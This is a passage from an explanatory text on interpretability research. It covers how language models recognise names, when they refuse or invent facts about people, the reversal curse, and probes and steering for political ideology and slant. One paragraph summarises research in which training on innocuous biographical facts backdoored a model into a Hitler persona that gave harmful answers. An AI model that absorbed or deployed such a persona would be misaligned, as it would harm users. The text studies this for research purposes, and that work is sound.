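Ferrando and colleagues found that the parts of Gemma that extract the requested fact from a name's vector attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even for known names. The feature therefore seems to help control whether the model attempts recall at all.

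The features came from autoencoders trained on Gemma before its chatbot training, yet they still affected refusals afterwards. Gemma had apparently learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones just by predicting text, and chatbot training then connected this to refusing. The features were less closely linked to Gemma's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unfamiliar names, so asking a chatbot whether it has heard of someone is a poor way to find out.

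### A refusal that recognition switches off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Before chatbot training, a language model always has to predict some next word, so nothing leads it to hold back. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, Haiku continued with "pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

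The researchers traced which features led to that apology. A group of "can't answer" features turned out to be active by default whenever a user asked something. Recognising a name suppresses them:

1. The question activates the "can't answer" features, whoever it is about.
2. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate more general "known entity" features.
3. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".
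4. If the name is Michael Batkin, nothing inhibits them, and the model declines.

When Anthropic activated the "known answer" features artificially during the Batkin question, Haiku fairly consistently claimed that he played chess.

The same thing can happen without anyone interfering. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of Anthropic's own researchers, it answered that it didn't know. The "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy question, Haiku declined to answer that too. Recognising Karpathy's name had switched off the refusal, even though the model lacked the particular fact.

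If this holds more widely, models are most likely to invent facts about moderately well-known people, such as a regional politician or an academic, whose names might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model has few facts to recall. For a head of state, the model has plenty of facts to recall, and a completely unknown name triggers the refusal. This is an extrapolation from one well-studied example, not a measured rate.

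The details also differ between the two models. In Gemma, amplifying the unknown-name feature was very effective, while amplifying the known-name feature was much less so. In Haiku, activating the known-name features made the model invent facts, but activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question. The Anthropic experiments also needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. The link between recognition and refusal seems well supported, but how it is implemented probably differs between models.

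### Reading the signal is easier than using it

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model trained to reason before answering. He used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the best single feature separates known from unknown names. AUROC is the probability that the feature scores a randomly chosen known name higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect feature would score 1.

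| Method | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single feature | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Linear probe | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |

The intervals overlap, and Vicentino treats the two as statistically indistinguishable. An even simpler probe, based on the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names, scored 0.859. So the signal exists in this model as well, and it is again clearest in the middle layers. An ordinary probe finds it at least as well as an autoencoder does, though the autoencoder also provides a feature that people can inspect.

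He then tested whether the signal could make the model better calibrated, meaning that it answers when it has the fact and declines when it doesn't. Steering with the best feature had no effect on calibration. Removing 200 features at once did, and the result was four to eight standard deviations from that of removing 200 random features. He did not treat this as enough to claim success.

Vicentino instead had Claude grade the answers. For known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. The intervention made the model invent more without helping it recall anything, so he concludes that the circuit he found induces hallucination and does not control calibration.

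The model starts out answering only 8% of questions correctly about entities it supposedly knows, so either the questions are very hard or the labels for which entities it knows are loose. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. Still, a count of refusals can't show whether the remaining answers are true, and this applies to the Gemma results too. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, also found internal directions associated with making up facts about unknown entities, and changed the model's behaviour by steering along them. This is further evidence that such directions have causal influence, but changing how often a model invents facts is easier than making its answers correct.

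### What an invented biography is made of

Once the model has started to answer, a likely source for what it writes is the kind of general statistics that the model in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments learned before it could link facts to individuals. A model with only those statistics can write a fluent biography that doesn't describe any particular person.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of "the Leeds dentist Ellen Marsh", the invented private citizen from earlier. If the model doesn't decline, the words "Leeds" and "dentist" make certain continuations likely, perhaps a degree from a northern English university and a practice in the city centre. Each invented detail becomes part of the text that the model uses to predict the next one. If it has written that she graduated in 1998, it will probably give her a first job around 1999. The biography ends up consistent because the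 model builds on its own guesses, so the consistency isn't evidence that any of it is true.

This also makes it easy to mix true and false details. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT correctly gave the hometown and number of children of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, but falsely said he had murdered two of them. The article fairly calls the reason completely unclear. Training experiments and the Haiku circuit support the idea that a model can go from general statistics to an invented biography, but no one can tell from a finished reply which mechanism produced a particular accusation.

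### Facts that run one way

A model can also fail to recall facts it has about a person, depending on how the question is worded. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave its name to this problem, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

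Their cleanest evidence comes from invented celebrities. They trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 differently worded versions of each fact. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description did. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

| Order in training | Correct in the same direction | Correct in reverse |
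| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Training on more data, changing the model's size and adding examples of other facts stated in both orders didn't help. However, a model can easily infer the name from the description if the original sentence is in its prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores in the weights.

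In the test with real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This result is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences were in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have declined some questions because it was trained to protect people's privacy. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry, so privacy training can't be the whole explanation.

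The likely reason is that the training text rarely names the parent first. Articles about Tom Cruise mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so the model learns to predict her name from his. It has few examples from which to learn the reverse.

If someone types their own name into a chatbot and it gives no information about them, that is weak evidence that the model's weights hold nothing about them. A model might correctly answer "Who runs the bakery on Mill Street?" but give no information when asked about the baker by name.

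Newer models do much better but still show the gap. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse, on Wikipedia facts that the models had demonstrably stored. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. These facts cover much more than parents and children, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the 79% and 33%.

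Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions. The reverse direction was no harder in this format, and for 9 of the 13 models it was easier. They take this to mean that the models have the association in both directions and that the only difficulty is recall. I'm not fully convinced, because if the options for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son include Tom Cruise, a model can check whether his name leads to hers, which only requires the son-to-mother association it already has.

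Other evidence suggests that models store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse, including ones that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods worked only when the model was explicitly trained to predict the entity that answers the reverse question. Inside the models, the two directions looked more like two entries than one shared fact.

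A simpler fix may exist for some relationships. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes training a model on 100 randomly matched couples. With only statements of the form "the husband of Alice is Bob", the model never named the wife when given the husband. The researchers then added statements that amount to "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy in the reverse direction rose to nearly 50%, even though the added statements are true by definition and don't mention Bob.

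In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in late 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, written as the model's answers about itself. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him, but the model took on Hitler's persona and began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This looks at first like the opposite of the reversal curse, because the model went from a set of descriptions to the person they describe, which is roughly what GPT-3 could not do with Daphne Barrington.

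The two results are compatible. GPT-3 had to learn about Barrington only from sentences that ran in one direction. The other model's weights already held information about Hitler, from a vast amount of text that gave the facts in every order, and the new training only had to point towards him. So removing a famous person's name from training data may not stop a model from connecting the remaining facts to that person. If the person is obscure, the model may have nothing to connect those facts to, but the Hitler experiment doesn't test that case.

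### Mistaking one person for another

So far we have assumed that a name picks out one person. Suppose a champion cyclist is also called Ellen Marsh, and hundreds of articles have been written about her. Her name produces the same tokens as the dentist's. If the Haiku account applies, the name will seem familiar to the model, which will suppress the refusal, and the facts most easily available will be the cyclist's.

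Context can separate the two women, but its position may matter because attention only moves information forward. The vector at "Marsh" can include her job in "the Leeds dentist Ellen Marsh", but not in "Ellen Marsh, the Leeds dentist", where the job comes after the name. The model can still combine the name and the job at later positions, so an error isn't inevitable. This limit follows from the design of the models, but how often it causes mix-ups in practice would need testing.

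A model can also connect a name to the right events but give the person the wrong role. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent many years reporting on criminal trials. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself, and it described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse. heise mentions the case without naming him and attributes it to ChatGPT. It says the error arose because the chatbot mixed him up with the cases he wrote about.

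That explanation is plausible given how recall works. The words that Geva and colleagues read from Joe Montana's vector, such as "quarterback", were associations with no grammar attached. A court reporter's name appears next to "abuse", "trial" and "convicted" in article after article. If the vector for his name picks up those words but not who did what, the model may describe him as the convict, because sentences linking a name to a conviction are most often about the person convicted.

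But this is an inference from the output, since nobody outside Microsoft could inspect the activations behind the reply. Copilot also searches the web, so the mix-up may have happened while the model was summarising Bernklau's own bylined articles, rather than because of anything stored in its weights. An experiment could separate the two explanations by testing an open model on invented court reports, with and without the reports in its prompt, and checking whether the model starts to process the reporter's name like a defendant's.

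### Names that arrive in pieces

Recognition may also depend on whether the model receives a name as one token or several. The voter-roll study by Nayeem and Rafiei found a gender gap in this as well as the racial one. Among the more common names, 49.8% of those typical of men were a single token in at least one of the 12 vocabularies, compared with 25.7% of those typical of women. The figure was 64.8% for names typical of white men and 12.1% for names typical of Black women.

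They also tested whether the difference is still visible inside the models. They built 200 pairs of names, one a single token and the other two or three tokens, matched on frequency, length, and associated race and gender. They put the names into prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment and a loan. In a layer before the output, they read off how probable the model found various adjectives, each with a weight from −5 to 5:

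score = sum of (probability of adjective × its weight)

For the fellowship, "excellent" had a weight of 5 and "promising" had 0.94, while "lacking" had a negative weight. For the medical assessment, "worried" counted as positive because the score measured concern about the patient.

Single-token names scored higher on all four tasks, averaged over three small open models. The gap was 0.131 for promise in the fellowship and 0.072 for competence in the job, with smaller gaps for medical concern and for trustworthiness in the loan. In probability, this was a shift of two to three percentage points towards the relevant adjectives. The gap appeared within all eight combinations of race and gender, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between those groups. One of the three models, Ministral, scored single-token names lower on the loan task.

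It's hard to say what this means for users, because the gaps for the job and the medical assessment had reversed direction by the final layer. Nayeem and Rafiei also shifted the activations at each name along an axis such as competence, and the model's later choice between two options moved as expected in nearly every pair. This shows that the models use these axes when they choose, but not that splitting a name into pieces causes the gap, because the intervention didn't change the tokens.

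Nayeem and Rafiei don't present tokenization as an isolated cause. They matched names by how common they are among Florida voters, which is a poor guide to how often the names appeared in the models' training data. They also measured the models' impressions of applicants and patients, not their recall of facts about real people. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether a model finds it harder to recognise someone whose name is split into several tokens, or more easily invents things about them.

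## How a politician's ideology is encoded

A politician's ideology, unlike whom they married, is a matter of degree, and usually no single sentence in the training data settles it. Yet a chatbot can readily tell you that Elizabeth Warren is more liberal than Susan Collins, so the model must somehow encode the two senators' relative positions. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) found that a probe can estimate such positions from a model's activations.

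A model can relate to a politician's position in three distinct ways. It may contain information about the position, which it can report or a probe can find. It may be able to imitate the position by writing what the politician would plausibly say. Or its answers may favour the position when nobody has asked it to play a part. The probing and steering experiments test the first two and provide very little evidence about the third.

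### A score from votes

To train a probe, researchers need a number for each politician's ideology. They usually use DW-NOMINATE, which places US legislators on a liberal-conservative scale based on their recorded votes. The method assumes that each legislator has a preferred point in a space of possible policies and tends to vote for whichever outcome is closer to it. It then estimates the points that best fit the actual votes, so legislators who usually vote together end up close to each other.

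The main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Warren's score is towards the −1 end, and Republican senator Rand Paul's is towards the 1 end. Collins, a moderate Republican, falls between them. Kim and colleagues' conference slides cite an estimate that this one dimension explains 83% of the variation in how members of Congress vote.

The score is based on how a politician votes, which can differ from their reputation. Ilhan Omar, a Democrat on the left of her party, has sometimes voted against Democratic bills because they didn't go far enough. Republicans opposed the same bills, so her score is closer to the centre than her politics. A model trained on a lot of news about Omar might place her on the far left, and the probe's prediction would then count as an error.

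### Reading the score from attention heads

Kim and colleagues studied 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), including replacements, non-voting delegates and the president. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b to generate a statement by each politician, and started each reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". Vicuna is Llama 2 with further training, so the three models are not fully independent tests.

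The attention in each layer of these models consists of 32 heads that work in parallel. With 32 layers, that makes 1,024 heads per model. The researchers recorded the activations of every head at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the statement. They then trained a separate linear probe for each head:

predicted score = θ · x

Here x is the head's vector of activations, typically 128 numbers in models of this size, and θ is a list of weights, one for each number. Training chooses the θ that minimises

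Σ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where yᵢ is the DW-NOMINATE score of lawmaker i. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression. Without the second term, a probe could use its many weights to fit accidents in the data, since it learns from only 276 lawmakers at a time. Kim and colleagues tried several values of λ and settled on 1.

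They randomly split the lawmakers in half, trained on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped. They measured success by the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the lawmakers with the real one. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Best single head | Layer of that head | Average of the 32 best heads | Best non-linear probe |
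| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 15 | 0.870 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 16 | 0.864 | 0.838 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 24 | 0.885 | 0.872 |

Many heads in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, reached about 0.8. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, even the best heads reached only about 0.15, so the probes can't simply fit any set of labels. Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, which suggests that the information lies roughly along a straight line in the activations.

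### How much of this is party?

The two parties barely overlap on DW-NOMINATE any more, so a model that only knew who was a Democrat and who was a Republican would already get a high correlation. How high is easy to work out if we assume that the parties are the same size and that every Republican scores above every Democrat:

| What the prediction gets right | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Party only, with everyone in a party given the same score | 0.87 |
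| Party, with a random order within each party | 0.75 |
| Party, with a correlation of 0.4 within each party | 0.85 |

A party label alone would therefore match the published results. But a probe gives each lawmaker a slightly different score, so the second row is a fairer comparison. The best heads exceed 0.75 by enough to suggest that they carry some information about differences within parties, though party alone could account for most of the published result.

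That extra information may not be ideology either. Republicans from Maine tend to be more moderate than Republicans from Alabama, so a model could rank two of them correctly from their states alone. Kim and colleagues report correlations with both parties pooled. Measuring the correlation within each party, controlling for the lawmaker's state, would be a much better test, and their data and code are public.

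Names carry a lot of party information. *C-QUERI* (2025), which presents a dataset of questions from congressional hearings, tested how well a classifier could guess the questioner's party. From a question's wording alone, the classifier was right 59% of the time, only 8 percentage points better than always guessing the more common party. When speakers' names stayed in the text, accuracy rose to 92%.

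In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) checked what a politician's name contributes inside the model by repeating the probing experiment with a prompt unrelated to politics. The prompt asked the model to write the politician's name backwards.

| Model | Political prompt | Reversing the name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 0.682 |
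| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.833 | 0.692 |

So most of the signal is present as soon as the model reads the name. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early layers add associations to a name's representation regardless of the question. The correlations are also close to the 0.75 that a model would get by separating politicians by party and ordering them randomly within each party. The political prompt adds some signal, but this control can't show whether that signal is ideology or more of the politician's public profile.

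Style is a less likely explanation for the original result, because the researchers recorded the activations before the model had written anything in the politician's voice. The activations could still reflect the style that the model was about to adopt.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B without giving it the politicians' names, and trained probes to tell the parties apart. In layer 18 the cross-validated AUROC was 0.935, although the model named the right party only 64.4% of the time when asked directly. Many of the tweets have no political content, which lowers the second figure more than the first. The model can therefore pick up partisanship from wording, without recognising a name. But the labels are party labels, so the experiment can't separate party from ideology, which Tam lists as a question for future work. The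 probe could also learn members' personal writing habits, unless each member's tweets are all in the training data or all in the test data.

### Legislators the model barely knows

A correlation over 552 lawmakers can also hide large differences between famous and obscure ones. Even if a model has few facts about a new member of the House, the name may hint at the member's party. Names often suggest gender and race, and most women and nearly all Black members of the 116th Congress were Democrats. A probe could therefore do better than chance on someone who never appeared in the model's training data. Testing the probe on invented names would show how much of the result comes from such guesses.

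The European Parliament offers a partial test, because its members get much less coverage in English. Nourji used the 695 members who sat between 1999 and 2004, with scores that political scientists had calculated from their votes using a similar method. The best heads reached correlations of 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.667 in Llama-3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen. The time period doesn't explain the drop, since members of the US Congress from the same years gave correlations between 0.798 and 0.874. Nourji suggests that the European politicians appear less often in the training data, and that much of the text about them is in other languages. The European left-right scale may also match the American one poorly, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

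The comparison with Congress is also imperfect because Europe has many parties. In Congress, knowing which of two parties each politician belongs to is enough to work out most of the ideological order. Ordering European politicians is harder, which could partly explain a lower correlation.

Nourji also tested whether the same heads matter for US and European politicians by correlating how well each head predicted the US legislators' scores with how well it predicted the Europeans'. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the model. When he compared either set of results with those from the name-reversal prompt, the correlation was only 0.48 to 0.62. He concludes that models represent the ideology of US and European politicians in partly the same place.

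The US and European prompts were almost identical, so a simpler explanation may be that some heads carry more information about whoever the prompt names. Those heads would also predict a politician's age or birthplace well. Training probes for a non-political property with the same prompts would test this. Nourji also ran no interventions on these heads.

### From politicians to newspapers

To check whether the probes had only memorised lawmakers' scores, Kim and colleagues tested them on 400 US news outlets without retraining. They asked the models for a statement from a news source, started the reply with "[outlet] reported that", and compared the probes' output with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels rate articles. The rank correlations were 0.798 for Llama, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

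This is good evidence that the direction isn't specific to members of Congress. It could still represent party rather than ideology, because a model could easily associate Fox News with Republicans and MSNBC with Democrats. Foreign parties are a slightly harder test. On 411 parties outside the US, the Llama probes' predictions had a correlation of only 0.531 with published left-right scores. The correlation was very high in New Zealand (0.920), Australia (0.916), Canada (0.883) and the United Kingdom (0.845), but negative in some countries. The direction seems to capture a left-right divide that fits English-speaking democracies but fits other countries poorly.

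### Pushing the model left or right

To find out whether the directions affect what a model writes, Kim and colleagues changed the activations of the most predictive heads at every token:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction that the probe learned, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary, and α sets the size of the shift along that direction. A negative α should make the text more liberal and a positive one more conservative. The researchers generated 1,134 short statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, and had GPT-4o rate their political slant. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, including both Democrats and Republicans.

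The statements moved in the expected direction. The correlation between α and the rating was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Llama's statement on immigration included the phrase "systemic injustices" when pushed to the left and was in favor of merit-based immigration when pushed to the right. Most of the text was incoherent beyond an α of about 30 in either direction.

The experiment also found information that a probe can read but steering can't use. One head in layer 26 of Llama predicted lawmakers' scores with a correlation of 0.84. Yet shifting only heads in layers 22 to 32 didn't change the politics of the text (a correlation of −0.02), while shifting heads in earlier layers gave a correlation of 0.54. The earlier layers may already have determined the content of the text.

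### Bias ratings, votes and pictures

Writing a more conservative statement is close to what the probes were trained on. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested whether the same kind of direction affects other political tasks in Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5.

In one task, the models had to classify 240 statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 lawmakers. Llama-2 labelled most of them conservative when Zhang pushed it to the left, and most of them liberal when he pushed it to the right. He compares this to a change in the model's point of view, since the centre looks conservative to someone far to the left. Qwen mostly behaved the same way.

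Llama-3.1 usually did the opposite, labeling more statements liberal when pushed to the left. Zhang thinks this model merges its own position with its perception of bias. But the push may simply have made the word "liberal" more likely, whatever the statement said. Many of the correlations in this test are above 0.8 in absolute value, but each comes from averages at only seven push strengths. They show how steady the trend is but give little indication of how large the effect was.

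Simulated votes were much harder to change through steering. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, Llama-3.1 shifted as expected, but steering Llama-2 to the right made it choose Biden more often. The persona may determine the answer so strongly that steering has little effect, or the choice of candidate may depend on something other than the direction being steered.

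In a third task, Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite statements neutrally. Pushing the model strongly to the left added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to text that it presented as neutral. Pushing it strongly to the right made the rewrites more conservative but also less coherent.

Zhang's 2026 thesis, also called *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, extends the work to images. He applied a direction learned from text to the activations of Qwen3-VL, which takes both text and pictures, as it processed official portraits of 550 members of Congress. The average score for a portrait correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. For 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58. He also steered an image generator, Janus-Pro. When he steered it far to the left, it produced a picture of Hillary Clinton in a Zhongshan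 suit, the style of jacket associated with Mao, and when he steered it far to the right, it produced one of her in black leather.

One problem with the portraits, which Zhang raises himself, is that the model may recognise the people, whose names he had used to train the probe. Portraits also show gender and race, which are related to party. He accepts that the direction mixes ideology with party and with recognising politicians, but argues that its success on so many tasks strengthens the case for a shared political dimension. This argument is only half convincing, because a direction that meant "associated with Republicans" would also transfer to bias ratings, portraits and pictures of rallies. The results show that the models link all these things, but not that they do so through ideology.

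### Several kinds of left and right

If ideology has more than one dimension, even a probe that predicts left-right scores perfectly would miss part of it. France's National Front, for example, is usually described as far right but supports some left-wing economic policies. A legislator who is left-wing on taxes and right-wing on abortion can get the same middling score as one who is moderate on both, and a probe trained on those scores can't learn to distinguish the two.

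Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore replaced the single axis with four:

- economic: equality or markets
- diplomatic: global cooperation or the nation
- civil: liberty or authority
- social: progress or tradition

The training data were pairs of left- and right-leaning statements rather than politicians' names, so recognising a politician can't explain the results. In layer 8 of Llama-3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for state authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28, the correlation had fallen to −0.17. So whether "left" and "right" get mixed up can depend on the layer.

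The 0.85 comes from a method that finds the direction along which the statements' activations vary most, without using the political labels. In an early layer, that direction could easily reflect a difference in wording. The results on statements from online political quizzes are more persuasive. A probe trained on a single left-right axis became less accurate on these statements, while the four separate probes remained accurate.

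The axes aren't independent in practice, though. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports that prompts that push a model in one political direction tend to move its answers on economic and social questions together. A single axis captures part of how models organise politics, much as it does for Congress, but it is a poor guide to a politician who combines views that don't usually go together.

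### Knowing, imitating and holding a position

Evidence that models encode where prominent US politicians stand comes from prompting as well as probes. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) describes earlier work in which O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT to place senators on an ideological scale. The answers correlated highly with the senators' NOMINATE scores. As with the probes, a high correlation across both parties may be due in large part to party affiliation.

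Steering can also make a model imitate one political side, but a convincing imitation can contain false claims. When Tam steered Llama 3.1 to the right and had it complete "Medicare for All would", it attributed a made-up warning about a "massive tax increase" to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman whose politics suited the argument. Tam could find no record of him saying it.

These findings don't show which politics a model favours, because a model needs some representation of conservatism to describe Rand Paul accurately, just as a historian does. One line of work has models cast their own votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses these votes to place 42 models among 1,327 members of Congress, but the prompt told each model to pretend to be a member of the House, so the models were still playing a role.

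The position of a model's activations along the probe's direction may not show the model's own opinion. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) measured Llama 3.1's activations on 84 prompts, some political and some about things like cooking steak. After the model's chatbot training, almost all the activations fell on the Republican side of the probe's dividing line, yet the model answered political prompts with balanced summaries of both sides. The line came from tweets, so it may not mark the political centre for other kinds of text.

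Kim and colleagues' results are puzzling in the same way. When their three models wrote essays without steering, the probes' average scores were slightly conservative. But in the steering experiment, GPT-4o rated the unsteered statements as liberal on average for all three models. The prompts were different, so the two measurements don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest opposite conclusions about the models' politics.

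## When an association becomes political slant

A model that associates Rand Paul with low taxes has learned something true about him. But if the same model also rates a speech as less clear when his name is on it, nothing about his politics justifies the lower rating, because the words are equally clear whoever said them. Ideology probes don't test for this kind of political slant, in which a model treats people or positions differently according to their politics and neither the facts nor the task justifies the difference.

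### The argument and its weak points

The case that a model is slanted about a particular politician has three premises:

1. The model links the politician to certain traits, such as honesty or extremism.
2. The link is inaccurate, or it is more favourable or hostile than the politician's record supports.
3. The link changes the model's output on tasks where it shouldn't matter.

The usual objection to the first premise is that the question created the link. A model that has to pick the more honest of two senators will name one, even if its weights favour neither. It might name the other if the question listed them in the reverse order.

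The second premise needs a baseline, and people disagree about what it should be. One option is symmetry, meaning equal warmth towards both sides. But suppose three of ten left-wing politicians have corruption convictions and none of ten right-wing ones do. A model could describe both groups equally warmly only by playing down the convictions or being unfairly cold to the right. Another option is the politician's record, but then someone has to decide which parts of it count for or against them. Two people can agree that a senator voted against a climate bill and disagree about whether the vote was good.

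Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, argue that neutrality is culturally and ideologically defined. They favor having many models with different outlooks, and openness about how companies design them. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, wants models to be factually accurate and to avoid taking sides on most lawful moral questions that divide the public. The disagreement matters most for tone and emphasis, since inventing a criminal conviction is an error on either view.

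A politician's name is sometimes relevant to a model's task. A model asked whether a senator will keep a promise should use what it has learned about that senator, because the answer depends on who the senator is. It shouldn't use that knowledge when checking the spelling in the senator's speech.

Even if all three premises hold for one politician, the slant may not be political. The model's output about a senator might be hostile because of a widely reported scandal. Only a pattern across many politicians from both sides can show that politics is the reason.

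### A name-swap test

A name swap avoids much of the dispute about baselines because it changes only the name attached to a text. Suppose a researcher asks a model to score eight speeches about road repairs for clarity, from 0 to 100. The researcher submits each speech twice, in separate conversations, once under a Democratic senator's name and once under a Republican senator's name.

| Speech | Credited to A | Credited to B | Difference |
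| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| 2 | 65 | 61 | 4 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| 4 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| 5 | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| 6 | 77 | 74 | 3 |
| 7 | 62 | 61 | 1 |
| 8 | 69 | 61 | 8 |

The average difference is 32 / 8 = 4 points in A's favour. If the name made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to go either way, so the researcher can try every combination of signs and count how often the total is at least 32 points from zero. Eight speeches give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Six of them have totals that far from zero, so the probability of a gap at least this large by chance is 6/256, or about 2.3%.

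That is decent evidence that the model treats these two names differently on these speeches, but it doesn't show that party is the reason, because A might be more famous. The researcher would need to repeat the test with many pairs of senators, matched on traits such as seniority and fame, and check whether the gap keeps favouring the same party. Out of 100 pairs, about five would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance.

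Scoring the speeches with no name attached also helps. If they average 69 without a name, roughly what they got under A's, the model is marking B down rather than marking A up. The speeches should also be ones that either senator might plausibly give. A speech calling for a ban on private health insurance would be odd coming from Rand Paul, and the model might mark it down for the mismatch.

### How models describe political figures

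Buyl and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, without swapping names. They asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the official UN languages that each model supported. To imitate ordinary use, they began with a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive".

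The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and grouped the people rated using 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. Ratings varied across models and languages mainly along a scale running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. US models working in English were more favourable than Chinese models working in Chinese towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable towards many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

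The American models, all 2024 versions, also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more positive about figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more positive about those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

If two models really describe the same person with different degrees of warmth, at least one of them must differ from any baseline we choose, but the ratings don't show which one. The ratings also depend on how each model judges its own text. One might call a dry summary of Snowden's life "neutral" while another calls it "positive". Having a single model rate all the descriptions would remove that problem, but its politics could then affect every score.

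Rozado asked 20 chatbots for commentary on 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, as well as leaders of Western countries. Each chatbot answered 15 prompts per figure, producing 4,350 texts. A single rater, GPT-4o-mini, scored each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) towards its subject. The chatbots tended to be more positive about figures left of centre than about those right of centre.

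Rozado compared the averages for the two groups without adjusting for what the individuals had done, so the gap may reflect real differences in their records as well as slant. The groups also included journalists and foreign leaders, so the comparison covers more than how models treat US officeholders. He combined this measure with three others, including political questionnaires, into an overall ranking. Google made both the least slanted chatbot in the ranking, a small Gemma model, and the most slanted, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the maker alone doesn't predict a model's slant.

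### Values implied by forced choices

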